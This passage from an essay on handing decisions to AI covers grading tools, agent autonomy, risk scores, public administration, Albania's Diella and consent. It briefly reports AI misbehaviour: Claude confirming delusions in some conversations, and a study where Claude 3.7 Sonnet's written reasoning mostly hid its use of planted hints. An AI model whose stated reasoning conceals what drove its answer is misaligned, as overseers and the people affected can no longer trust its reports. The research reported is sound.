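25p − 15(1 − p) percentage points,

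which is a gain whenever p is above 37.5%. Ordinary chatbots do far better than that on short puzzles. The participants may have brought a habit that serves them well at home into a laboratory where somebody had planted errors. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' view that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. That is a lot to infer from puzzles that people solved with a chatbot on hand. The experiments do show that people miss errors they could have caught, but they can't show whether people who rely on AI for years lose the ability to catch them.

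### What people delegate in private

The largest study of this kind outside the laboratory is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product, and outsiders can't examine the conversations. However, the results don't make Claude look good, and the authors have published the instructions they used to classify conversations.

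They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody's values are, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these. A user who asks Claude which partner is in the wrong, and accepts the verdict, risks adopting a value judgement that isn't hers. A user who repeatedly asks what to text a girlfriend, and sends the answers word for word, has delegated her side of the relationship to Claude.

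Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe delegation of value judgements and of actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development. People seem to hand over the most judgement where they have no way to test whether the answer is wrong.

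About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) contained evidence that a user had acted against her own values. Typically she had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider this figure a likely minimum, because many people who regret a message won't return to tell the chatbot.

The classification could also have overcounted severe cases. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated just 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076% would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

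They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and a thumbs up for a text message may only reflect how well it was written. But if people approve of conversations that mislead them, their approval is poor evidence that they were right to delegate.

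The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. Users may have become more trusting or more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun leaving ratings, but the data aren't enough to separate these explanations.

### Permission in advance

Programmers have gone further and let AI act without asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requests approval for each action unless the user changes the settings. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users approve 93% of these requests. That could mean that nobody reads the requests, or that users read them carefully and find most of them harmless.

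Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let an AI agent run without any approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions do so over 40% of the time. It describes this as trust that builds steadily, but adds that some users may be adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who dislike the agent also tend to stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions were probably more trusting to begin with.

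Experienced users interrupt AI agents more often than newer users do. According to a summary of the data on the website jc-aiwiki, the interruption rate is 5% for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users. Experienced users seem to stop approving every action and supervise more generally instead, as a manager might with a new employee who has proved reliable. This large-scale behaviour counts against the idea that trust always makes people passive. But an agent that works for longer between messages also gives its user more time to interrupt, so a higher rate doesn't prove closer attention.

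Anthropic also says that users give its models less freedom than the models could handle. The company may be right, but it sells the agent and benefits if people use it more freely. We also can't infer much about Lena from programmers, because faulty code often crashes, while an incorrect mark looks the same as a correct one.

### What people hand over

"Letting AI decide" covers very different practices, and the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, proposes sorting them by two questions. How much judgement does the user delegate to the language model? And how much epistemic control does she keep, meaning control over the knowledge on which the result rests? Lena might use the same tool in four ways:

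| | Lena has read the essay | Lena has not read the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Little judgement delegated | She decides the mark and asks the tool to tidy up her comments | She asks for a summary and decides the mark from that |
| Much judgement delegated | She asks the tool for a mark and compares it with what she read | She enters whatever mark the tool gives |

The summary's influence is easy to underestimate. Lena still decides the mark, but if the tool leaves out an essay's one original argument, she can't give credit for it. Mühlhoff holds that using AI is ethically defensible only while it remains a tool, which requires that people keep control of the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and can justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise delegation risks becoming what he calls moral abdication.

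Automated grading is one of Mühlhoff's two case studies, and he has also tested the software. *Chatbots im Schulunterricht* (Muehlhoff and Henningsen, 2024) reports an earlier test of a tool from the company Fobizz. He and Sean Quägwer later submitted simulated pupils' texts to two other tools, FelloFish and Edaira. Identical texts received marks that differed by up to 24 percentage points in FelloFish and 35 in Edaira, according to *Rebuttal zu unseren Studien über KI-Korrektur- und Feedbacktools für den Schulunterricht* (Mühlhoff, 2026). *New Article* (Mühlhoff, 2026) reports that the tools also tended to give higher marks to texts that copied their suggested wording than to independent revisions with equivalent content, so pupils could learn to get better marks by letting the software write.

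Teachers are inconsistent too. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same English papers to well over a hundred teachers, whose marks for a single paper differed by more than 30 points. So inconsistency alone doesn't show that the tools grade worse than people. But a teacher who has read an essay can point to the paragraph that lost marks, and a pupil can argue with her about it. If Lena hasn't read the essay, she has no reasons of her own to give, even if the tool is perfectly consistent.

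Mühlhoff's other case is contract termination in public administration. ProPublica investigated an example at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, joined the Department of Government Efficiency, which was looking for contracts to cancel. By his second day he had written a program that used a language model to label contracts "MUNCHABLE" if Veterans Affairs could do without them. The program flagged more than 2,000.

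Lavingia's instructions to the model show how much judgement he delegated. ProPublica found that he told the model to spare "direct patient care" and to find contracts that promoted diversity, but didn't define diversity programmes or explain how to recognise a reasonable price. Leaving terms undefined leaves the judgement to the model, much as setting the dial to "maximize profit" did in the die-roll experiments. Lavingia also gave up most of his epistemic control, because the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. For one contract, which covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, the model found none of the details it was meant to extract but still labelled the contract munchable.

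Lavingia says that employees reviewed every contract before anyone cancelled it. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." His defence is that he used the program as a tool and left the judgement to others. But he gave the employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, so the model had already influenced which ones they would consider cancelling. Their ability to judge the contracts independently depended on how much time and information they had.

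### A series of sensible decisions

The grading tools and the contract program made obvious mistakes, so people had good reason not to rely on them. The law professor Thomas Smith considers advice that is reliably better than a person's own judgement. His essay *The Death of Judgment?*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), runs roughly as follows:

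1. When a machine's advice is reliably better than your own judgement, it is often rational to follow it.
2. People keep their judgement in working order by using it.
3. Someone who follows the machine throughout a career uses her judgement less and less, especially if her employer asks for reasons only when she departs from its advice.
4. So a series of decisions that were each sound may erode the abilities on which meaningful human control depends.

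Philosophers have defended a strong version of the first premise, called the "preemption view". It holds that once you recognise an authority on a question, you should adopt its belief and not use your own evidence and reasoning at all. *Facing AI* (2023) applies this view to AI.

Letting AI decide is tempting when it is more accurate than the person using it. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions about scans and is right 90% of the time, while her software is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent. They will disagree on an average of 14 scans in every 100. The software will be right on 9.5 of those (0.95 × 0.10 × 100) and the doctor on 4.5 (0.90 × 0.05 × 100). The software is therefore right in about 68% of their disagreements, so she should follow it unless she has some special reason to doubt it.

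If years of following the software reduce her accuracy to 70%, then in every 100 scans there will be, on average, 28.5 where only the software is right and 3.5 where only she is. The software is then right in 89% of their disagreements, so her loss of skill gives her an even stronger reason to follow it.

Her skill was still worth having, because a disagreement can prompt a colleague to take another look. When she is 90% accurate, she disagrees with the software on 14 scans in 100, and those include 4.5 of its 5 errors. At 70%, her colleague has to check 32 scans to find 3.5 errors. Smith expects the benefits of human judgement to become harder to measure as machines improve, and this example supports him. If the software is right 99.5% of the time, her disagreements expose fewer than one error in every 200 scans even when she is 90% accurate, and a hospital might easily conclude that her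 skill isn't worth maintaining.

Some evidence supports the second premise. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

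Smith contrasts his case with Immanuel Kant's essay on enlightenment. Kant blamed people's dependence on others' guidance largely on laziness and cowardice, and told his readers to have the courage to use their own understanding. That advice is little use to the doctor, who doesn't lack courage and would harm patients if she overruled the software to prove her independence. *The perfect technological storm* warns that AI lulls people into moral complacency, but Smith's argument applies even to people who stay alert.

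### Hasn't it always been like this?

People have always depended on experts and tools. Hardly anybody can navigate by the stars, and few of us could check an engineer's calculations before crossing a bridge. Sharma and colleagues say that losing celestial navigation and gaining GPS isn't disempowering. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if a person needs it to see the world accurately, sense what matters to her or act on her values.

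The comparison with GPS works for most of what people ask AI to do. Someone who lets a chatbot convert recipes or fix spreadsheets gives up nothing she is likely to miss. The comparison works less well for relationships, where Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for disempowerment. A woman who can no longer tell, without asking a chatbot, whether her partner treats her badly has lost a kind of personal judgment that GPS never replaced.

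Relying on human experts keeps their skills in use. When a patient defers to her doctor, the doctor goes on practising medicine, and other doctors can notice if she does it badly. If all doctors defer to software, nobody may retain the skill needed to check it. A second opinion is also worth less if both doctors consult the same model, because they will tend to repeat the same mistakes. Our existing dependence on experts is therefore a much better argument for individuals relying on AI than for a whole profession doing so.

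Smith gives two reasons for preserving human judgement. In her own affairs, a person can weigh the value of taking part in the decision, and she may reasonably prefer a better answer to taking part. When an official decides about other people, those people have a claim to a decision by somebody who can answer for it, and the official can't waive that claim for them. Smith argues that a judge who uses a machine's analysis must adopt it as their own rather than merely sign it.

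Lena is more like the judge than like someone choosing her own holiday, because the marks affect her pupils. Smith regards preserving judgement as a problem of institutional design, and Lena's school could address it simply by hiding the tool's marks on 12 of her 120 essays, chosen at random, until she had entered her own. This would take her two hours a term and keep her in practice. If the tool had begun to get one mark in ten wrong, she would also have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of seeing at least one error.

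## How do institutions come to let AI decide about others?

Lena chose how far to rely on her grading tool. A caseworker in a large organisation has less choice, because other people buy her software, set her targets and decide what she must write down when she disagrees with the software. An organisation can therefore end up letting software decide even if nobody there is lazy or gullible.

### From purchase to routine approval

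Suppose a city council gives emergency grants to people who can't pay their rent, and buys software to score the applications. The contract calls it "decision support". At first Omar, a caseworker, reads each file and makes up his mind before looking at the score. His manager notices that he and the software usually agree, and sets a target of 40 files a day. The council's lawyers worry that caseworkers treat similar applicants differently, so they ask caseworkers to write a memo explaining any decision that departs from the score, but not decisions that agree with it.

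Omar works 450 minutes a day. Forty files at ten minutes each take 400 minutes, and each memo to override a score takes 25, so he has time for two memos. If the software gets 10% of cases wrong, he would need to write four. Even if he spots every mistake, he has to let two through or miss his target. The council sees only that he follows 95% of the scores. It concludes that the software is accurate and raises the target to 44 files, which leaves him ten minutes, too few for a memo.

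In practice the software now decides, since a different score would change the answer in almost every case, but no one chose to give it that role. The purchasing team bought it as an aid, the manager set a target, the lawyers wanted consistency, and Omar approved one file after another. The manager came closest to making that choice when he raised the target, since he could have asked why his staff so rarely disagreed with the software.

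From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The reported reasons included lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. Managers can also set targets for how closely staff follow the software. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, wanted staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted. The company said the algorithm was only a guide.

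People don't always come to defer to the software. In 2011 Kentucky made release without bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that this increased releases only slightly, and that the increase shrank as judges returned to their old habits. Giving a reason probably takes a judge very little effort, and no supervisor counts her departures. The pressure on Omar comes more from his workload and his manager than from the score.

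### Policy choices made by vendors

An organisation that buys software also adopts decisions that the vendor has already made. The best-known example is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed to estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime.

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with COMPAS scores that rated Loomis a high risk, and mentioned the scores when he sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis couldn't find out how the software weighed the information about him, because its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret.

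In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence. It also required future reports to warn judges about the score's limitations, including that the software's method is secret and that studies suggest it might rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and he may have been right, but nobody could check. The warnings don't help much either, because a judge who learns that a score of 8 may be unreliable still doesn't know whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4.

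Some of what the company settled was a matter of policy rather than statistics. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that a given score meant much the same risk of reoffending for either group. Both can be true. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people who reoffend at different rates:

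| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People the tool rates high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| High-risk people who don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

A tool that predicts reoffending can give equally reliable high-risk ratings in two groups, A and B, and catch 60% of reoffenders in each. Yet someone in group A who would never reoffend can still be more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as someone in group B who would never reoffend. Researchers have proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can have equally reliable ratings and also wrongly flag people and miss reoffenders at the same rates in each group. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. A legislature would have to debate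 that choice in public, but a vendor can make it while designing a product.

In 2019 the law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan argued that agencies often treat decision-making software as an ordinary purchase, like office furniture, and so skip the procedures they would follow when making policy. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that vendors gain so much influence because public bodies often lack the knowledge and infrastructure to use these systems well, while companies have both. As a result, they argue, functions shift away from institutions that answer to the public.

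Agencies can resist this secrecy. The Public Safety Assessment, another American risk tool, uses nine factors with published weights, so a court can see what it is adopting and argue about it. Northpointe's customers accepted secrecy as a condition, and a state backed by enough buyers could refuse it.

### Who may delegate a decision

Legislation usually gives a power to a particular office-holder, who generally may not delegate it without permission. Ministers cannot make every decision in person, so courts allow exceptions. In *Carltona* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that officials may act in a minister's name, since the minister answers to Parliament for what they do.

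It is doubtful whether that reasoning extends to software, so some legislatures have dealt with software directly. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's own. Since 2017, German law has allowed a fully automated administrative decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. A computer could therefore calculate a fixed fee, but not judge whether a tenant's hardship was severe enough for a grant.

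An official with discretion must also be willing to use it. Lawyers call failing to do so fettering. Britain's Board of Trade refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, challenged the refusal. In 1970 the House of Lords held that a public body may adopt such a rule if it is still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A risk score can work like the £25 limit. Omar's council may use it as a starting point, but it may not ignore an applicant who explains why her case is different.

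The council's target leaves Omar no time to act on what an applicant says, which is much harder to challenge than a rule against listening would be. A tenant who sues will see a refusal with Omar's name on it. To show that he never really exercised his discretion, she would need evidence about his targets and the memos.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 Australian case, raised the question of whether anyone had made a decision. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter accepting a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid, but the tax office later told him he still owed interest. An official had entered information into a computer system that generated the letter from a template, but hadn't checked the text before it went out.

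Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Nobody had gone through such a process about the interest, so the letter didn't contain a decision to cancel it. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, and that it was unfair for an agency to disown a letter that any reader would have taken as its decision.

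The majority reasonably worried that a clerical error could cost the public a large sum. But if, under their test, an automated letter refusing a grant isn't a decision either, the applicant may have nothing to appeal against. Legislation like the Migration Act avoids this problem by declaring the computer's output to be a decision, but many agencies use software without any such provision. *Pintarich* also leaves it unclear how much thought is enough, and so whether Omar's brief look at each file before he approves the score would count. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) point out in *The Digital Gorilla* that agencies rely more and more on AI while the standards for delegation, reasons and judicial review still assume human officials.

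### What administrative law suggests about AI

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, thinks administrative law is a good guide to delegating decisions to AI, particularly decisions about how to govern AI itself. He points out that legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. People who delegate to AI face the same two difficulties.

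He draws several lessons from American law. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must say so very clearly if it wants to delegate a question of major importance. Similarly, people might give an AI system clear instructions and let it work out the technical details of a safety threshold, while an accountable person decides whether to accept the result. Some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might need much closer human direction. The people affected should also have a chance to comment before a rule takes effect.

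Judges often can't tell whether an agency got the chemistry of a pollutant right, but they can check that it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, not ones invented later. Caputo would ask the same of AI. This is difficult with language models because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged this in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings will eventually make its real reasons easier to verify than those of human officials, who can also hide their motives.

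Until then, a requirement to give reasons could mislead people. If a fluent explanation had little to do with how the system reached its answer, it would still reassure the official who signs the decision, and it would make an error harder to notice.

### Does human review correct the software?

Most of these proposals rely on a person to check the result, and the evidence on whether people can do this is discouraging. In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making it acceptable for governments to use faulty software as long as somebody signs off on the results.

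Later research supports the first conclusion, with exceptions. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the rest did better. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

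A reviewer can reduce accuracy by overruling software that was right, but the software isn't always more accurate than the reviewer. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received the output of an algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and their colleagues found that it didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate.

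The best evidence for keeping human reviewers comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, the fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, although they didn't know about the fault. The staff had heard details from callers that helped them judge the cases for themselves. Review seems to work better when the reviewer has information that the software lacks, and a reviewer who sees only the software's summary has little chance of correcting it.

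An organisation can test which situation it is in. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to real X-rays. Omar's council could likewise add 50 files with deliberately wrong scores to the queue, and stop any that caseworkers missed from harming real tenants. If caseworkers caught ten, the true detection rate would probably lie between 11% and 33%, and the council could no longer claim that human review made its software safe. Green wanted agencies to produce such evidence before they adopt an algorithm.

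The rule against fettering requires somebody who can listen to an unusual case, and an applicant may want to talk to a person who can change the answer. These are good reasons to employ Omar even if his decisions are rarely more accurate than the score, though they hardly apply if he has no time to listen.

### Albania's virtual minister

Some governments announce that they are giving authority to AI. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a virtual minister. He claimed it would manage and award all public tenders and keep them entirely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. Diella had started as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. Its authority came from two presidential decrees, which made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, as Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës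 për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains. Parliament approved the cabinet on 18 September.

It is hard to find a decision that Diella has made. Rama said that he wasn't delegating final decisions to it, only the rapid processing of data (El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026)). A year after the appointment, the head of the public procurement agency described the project as still in development, and officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications (ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026)). In November 2026 Rama described a more modest role, in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents while Diella kept a virtual file on each business (Albeu's *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*).

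Prosecutors are investigating alleged bid-rigging at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella. They have charged the agency's director, whom a court placed under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for corruption. But the case shows a weakness in the argument that software is incorruptible because it has no friends or relatives. The people who write its specifications and control its data do have them, and someone could bribe those people to favour a bidder in ways that are hard to see from outside.

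Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court found that Diella is a tool without legal personality and was never a member of the cabinet. It also found that using AI can't create, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds the power remains responsible for anything done with the tool. The court didn't rule on the merits, because it held that the decrees weren't the sort of general rule it could review and that the members had no standing to raise a dispute over powers.

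Two judges dissented because they thought the court should have ruled on the merits, since a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility. Engin and colleagues defend a similar limit on delegation. They argue that even if an AI system had excellent judgement, decisions that use governing authority would still need somebody who can be held to account.

Diella is formally a minister but so far has little or no power over tenders, while Omar's software decides nearly every grant without any title. The court's ruling deals well with Diella's title, but it would do less about a procurement officer who approves whatever Diella recommends. That officer would be legally responsible for each contract even though Diella had chosen the winner.

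### AI in Medicare

The United States has gone further in practice. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people who are over 65 or disabled. Its traditional form rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient, which insurers call prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial in six states called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. CMS started WISeR without a specific vote in Congress, using the general power Congress gave it in 2010 to test new ways of paying for care.

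WISeR covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS had reason to look closely at these treatments, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years (CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, 2026) and government inspectors suspected fraud. In each of the six states, a different company uses AI to help check requests against Medicare's existing rules. CMS says that only a licensed clinician may recommend refusing payment (Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*).

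The company in Texas, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an article in the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, quotes this claim alongside an official estimate that 62% of requests in Texas succeeded at the first attempt. Even software that can only approve requests has some power over the patients whose requests it doesn't approve. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 patients' requests and sends the other 400 to a clinician. Those 400 patients must then convince someone who knows the software didn't approve their requests and who may have a long queue of similar cases.

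The companies also have a financial interest in these decisions. CMS pays them a share of the savings from care that Medicare doesn't fund, though it has said it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates (HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026)). The penalties are a safeguard, but they work best when patients appeal. An 83-year-old who gives up on a back procedure without appealing saves Medicare money and doesn't raise the company's appeal rate.

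The first good evidence of WISeR's effect appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. Neprash says the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The study also measures the effect of the whole programme rather than of AI specifically. Some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment because the paperwork was too much trouble, in which case neither software nor a clinician assessed the patient.

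The launch went badly in several places. CBS News describes a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because nobody had told him before his first trip that he needed approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records and received about 1,800 pages. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that, according to these records, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or plans to correct problems within three months. This is evidence that the launch was poorly prepared and that CMS was supervising its contractors.

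CMS chose to run this trial and said that AI should not make the final refusal. Whether clinicians really make that decision depends on facts the rule doesn't settle, such as how many cases each of them handles and how often they disagree with the software. CMS could publish both figures for each company.

### Choosing under pressure

Institutions often say that they had to automate. Suppose two insurers each earn $1 million a year and have staff review every claim. If one stops the reviews and cuts its prices, it attracts customers and earns $1.4 million, while the other earns $500,000. If both stop, competition leads them to pass the savings on to customers, and each earns $1 million again. Each insurer therefore earns more by stopping, whatever the other does. When both stop, customers get lower prices and more mistakes, whether or not they would have chosen that exchange.

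The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, warns that this kind of pressure could spread through whole economies and governments, because organisations that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti holds that a choice is voluntary unless the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. By this standard, an insurer that would earn $500,000 instead of $1 million if it kept the reviews probably has an acceptable alternative, but an insurer that would go bankrupt has a much stronger claim to have had no choice.

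Even then, the pressure on an insurer would come from what its rivals are allowed to do. A law requiring every insurer to review the riskiest claims would remove the competitive disadvantage of reviewing them. An insurer that says competition forced it to skip these reviews therefore has a reason to support such a law, and its excuse looks weak if it lobbies against one.

Public agencies face a different kind of pressure. Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030, and MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* presents Diella partly as an attempt to meet the EU's demands for action against corruption. Those demands did not include a virtual minister. CMS also had other options, such as cutting the price that Medicare pays for skin substitutes, which it did from January 2026. That cut saves money without requiring anyone to judge whether a particular patient needs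 one.

Sometimes the pressure to use AI is a good reason to use it. Caputo expects that regulators will need AI to keep up with the systems they oversee. Engin and colleagues argue that a government also fails the public by declining to use a system that would clearly serve people better. If Omar's council has 5,000 unread applications, some tenants will lose their homes while they wait for a more careful decision.

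A backlog like that could justify buying the software, but not every condition the council attached to its use, such as demanding memos only from staff who disagree. If the council can't afford enough caseworkers to hear unusual cases, the councillors who set the budget have helped decide how much authority the software has, even if they have never heard of it.

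## Do the people affected consent?

The tenants who apply to Omar's council had no part in its decision to buy software. But they chose to apply, and the form may have had a box to tick beside a sentence about automated processing. Ruth ticked a box like that when she applied for her loan. If her tick was valid consent, the lender has a good justification for letting software judge her.

Consent works by waiving a right. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines that he is late for a flight and asks to borrow your car. By agreeing, you release him from his duty not to take it. He might still be wrong to take it, for instance if his trip is unimportant and your family needs the car. Similarly, Ruth's tick might release the lender from a duty not to send her file to a scoring company, but it wouldn't make scoring her by race acceptable.

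Valid consent must be competent, informed and voluntary, and a ticked box doesn't show that Ruth's agreement was. Consent also needs a definite scope, and a person should normally be able to withdraw it while the activity she agreed to continues.

Competence is rarely a problem with loans, because lenders deal mostly with competent adults. But a 12-year-old in Lena's class may not understand what it means for software to grade her essays, so her parents would have to decide for her. Competence also varies with the decision. A man with early dementia may be competent to choose a film from a list of recommendations but not to consent to software managing his pension.

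### What Ruth would need to know

Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people often don't know when or how an automated system is judging them, and nobody can consent to something they don't know about. The lender could fix this by telling Ruth. Explaining how the software works is harder. A model may combine millions of features that affect one another, so an explanation Ruth could follow would either greatly simplify the whole model or cover only her own result. Stone and Mittelstadt add that she arguably also needs to know about the training data and how the lender uses the score. They expect some people will never understand such systems well enough to give meaningful consent.

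This may ask too much. Patients validly consent to a general anaesthetic without knowing how it works. They need to know what it is for, what could go wrong, how likely that is and what the alternatives are. By that standard, Ruth could validly consent after reading a single page explaining that software would score her, which records it would use, how often its scores were wrong for people like her and what would happen if she objected.

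The lender may be unable to write that page, because it never finds out how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Even an accurate figure can mislead. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. Among applicants who stated their race, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But 10.6% of individual positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Someone who knew only the overall figure could have badly misjudged her chances at a particular job.

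Good information is also useless if nobody reads it. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked people to join NameDrop, a social network they had invented. Fortune (2016) reports that 74% skipped the privacy policy and 98% missed the trick clauses in the terms of service. According to PCWorld, one clause required users to hand over their first-born child. Those who opened the privacy policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it takes about 30 minutes to read. People spent 51 seconds on the terms of service, which take 16 minutes (Slippery Rock Gazette's *It’s Worse than We Suspected*). YFile, York University's news site, describes results from NameDrop in which 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or a limb.

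It is usually sensible not to read a service's terms and policies. Someone who signed up to 50 services with documents as long as NameDrop's would need about 38 hours to read them all (50 × 46 minutes). She couldn't change the terms, so she could only use what she learned to decide whether to leave.

It doesn't always invalidate her consent either. Everybody expects to return a hire car with a full tank, so if you sign the contract without reading it, you have still agreed to do that, though not to give up your child. An unread agreement can plausibly cover what the signer had reason to expect. Over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so many applicants may expect software to assess them. Far fewer would guess that pymetrics reused their game results whenever they applied to another of its clients within 330 days.

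### What the tick covers, and for how long

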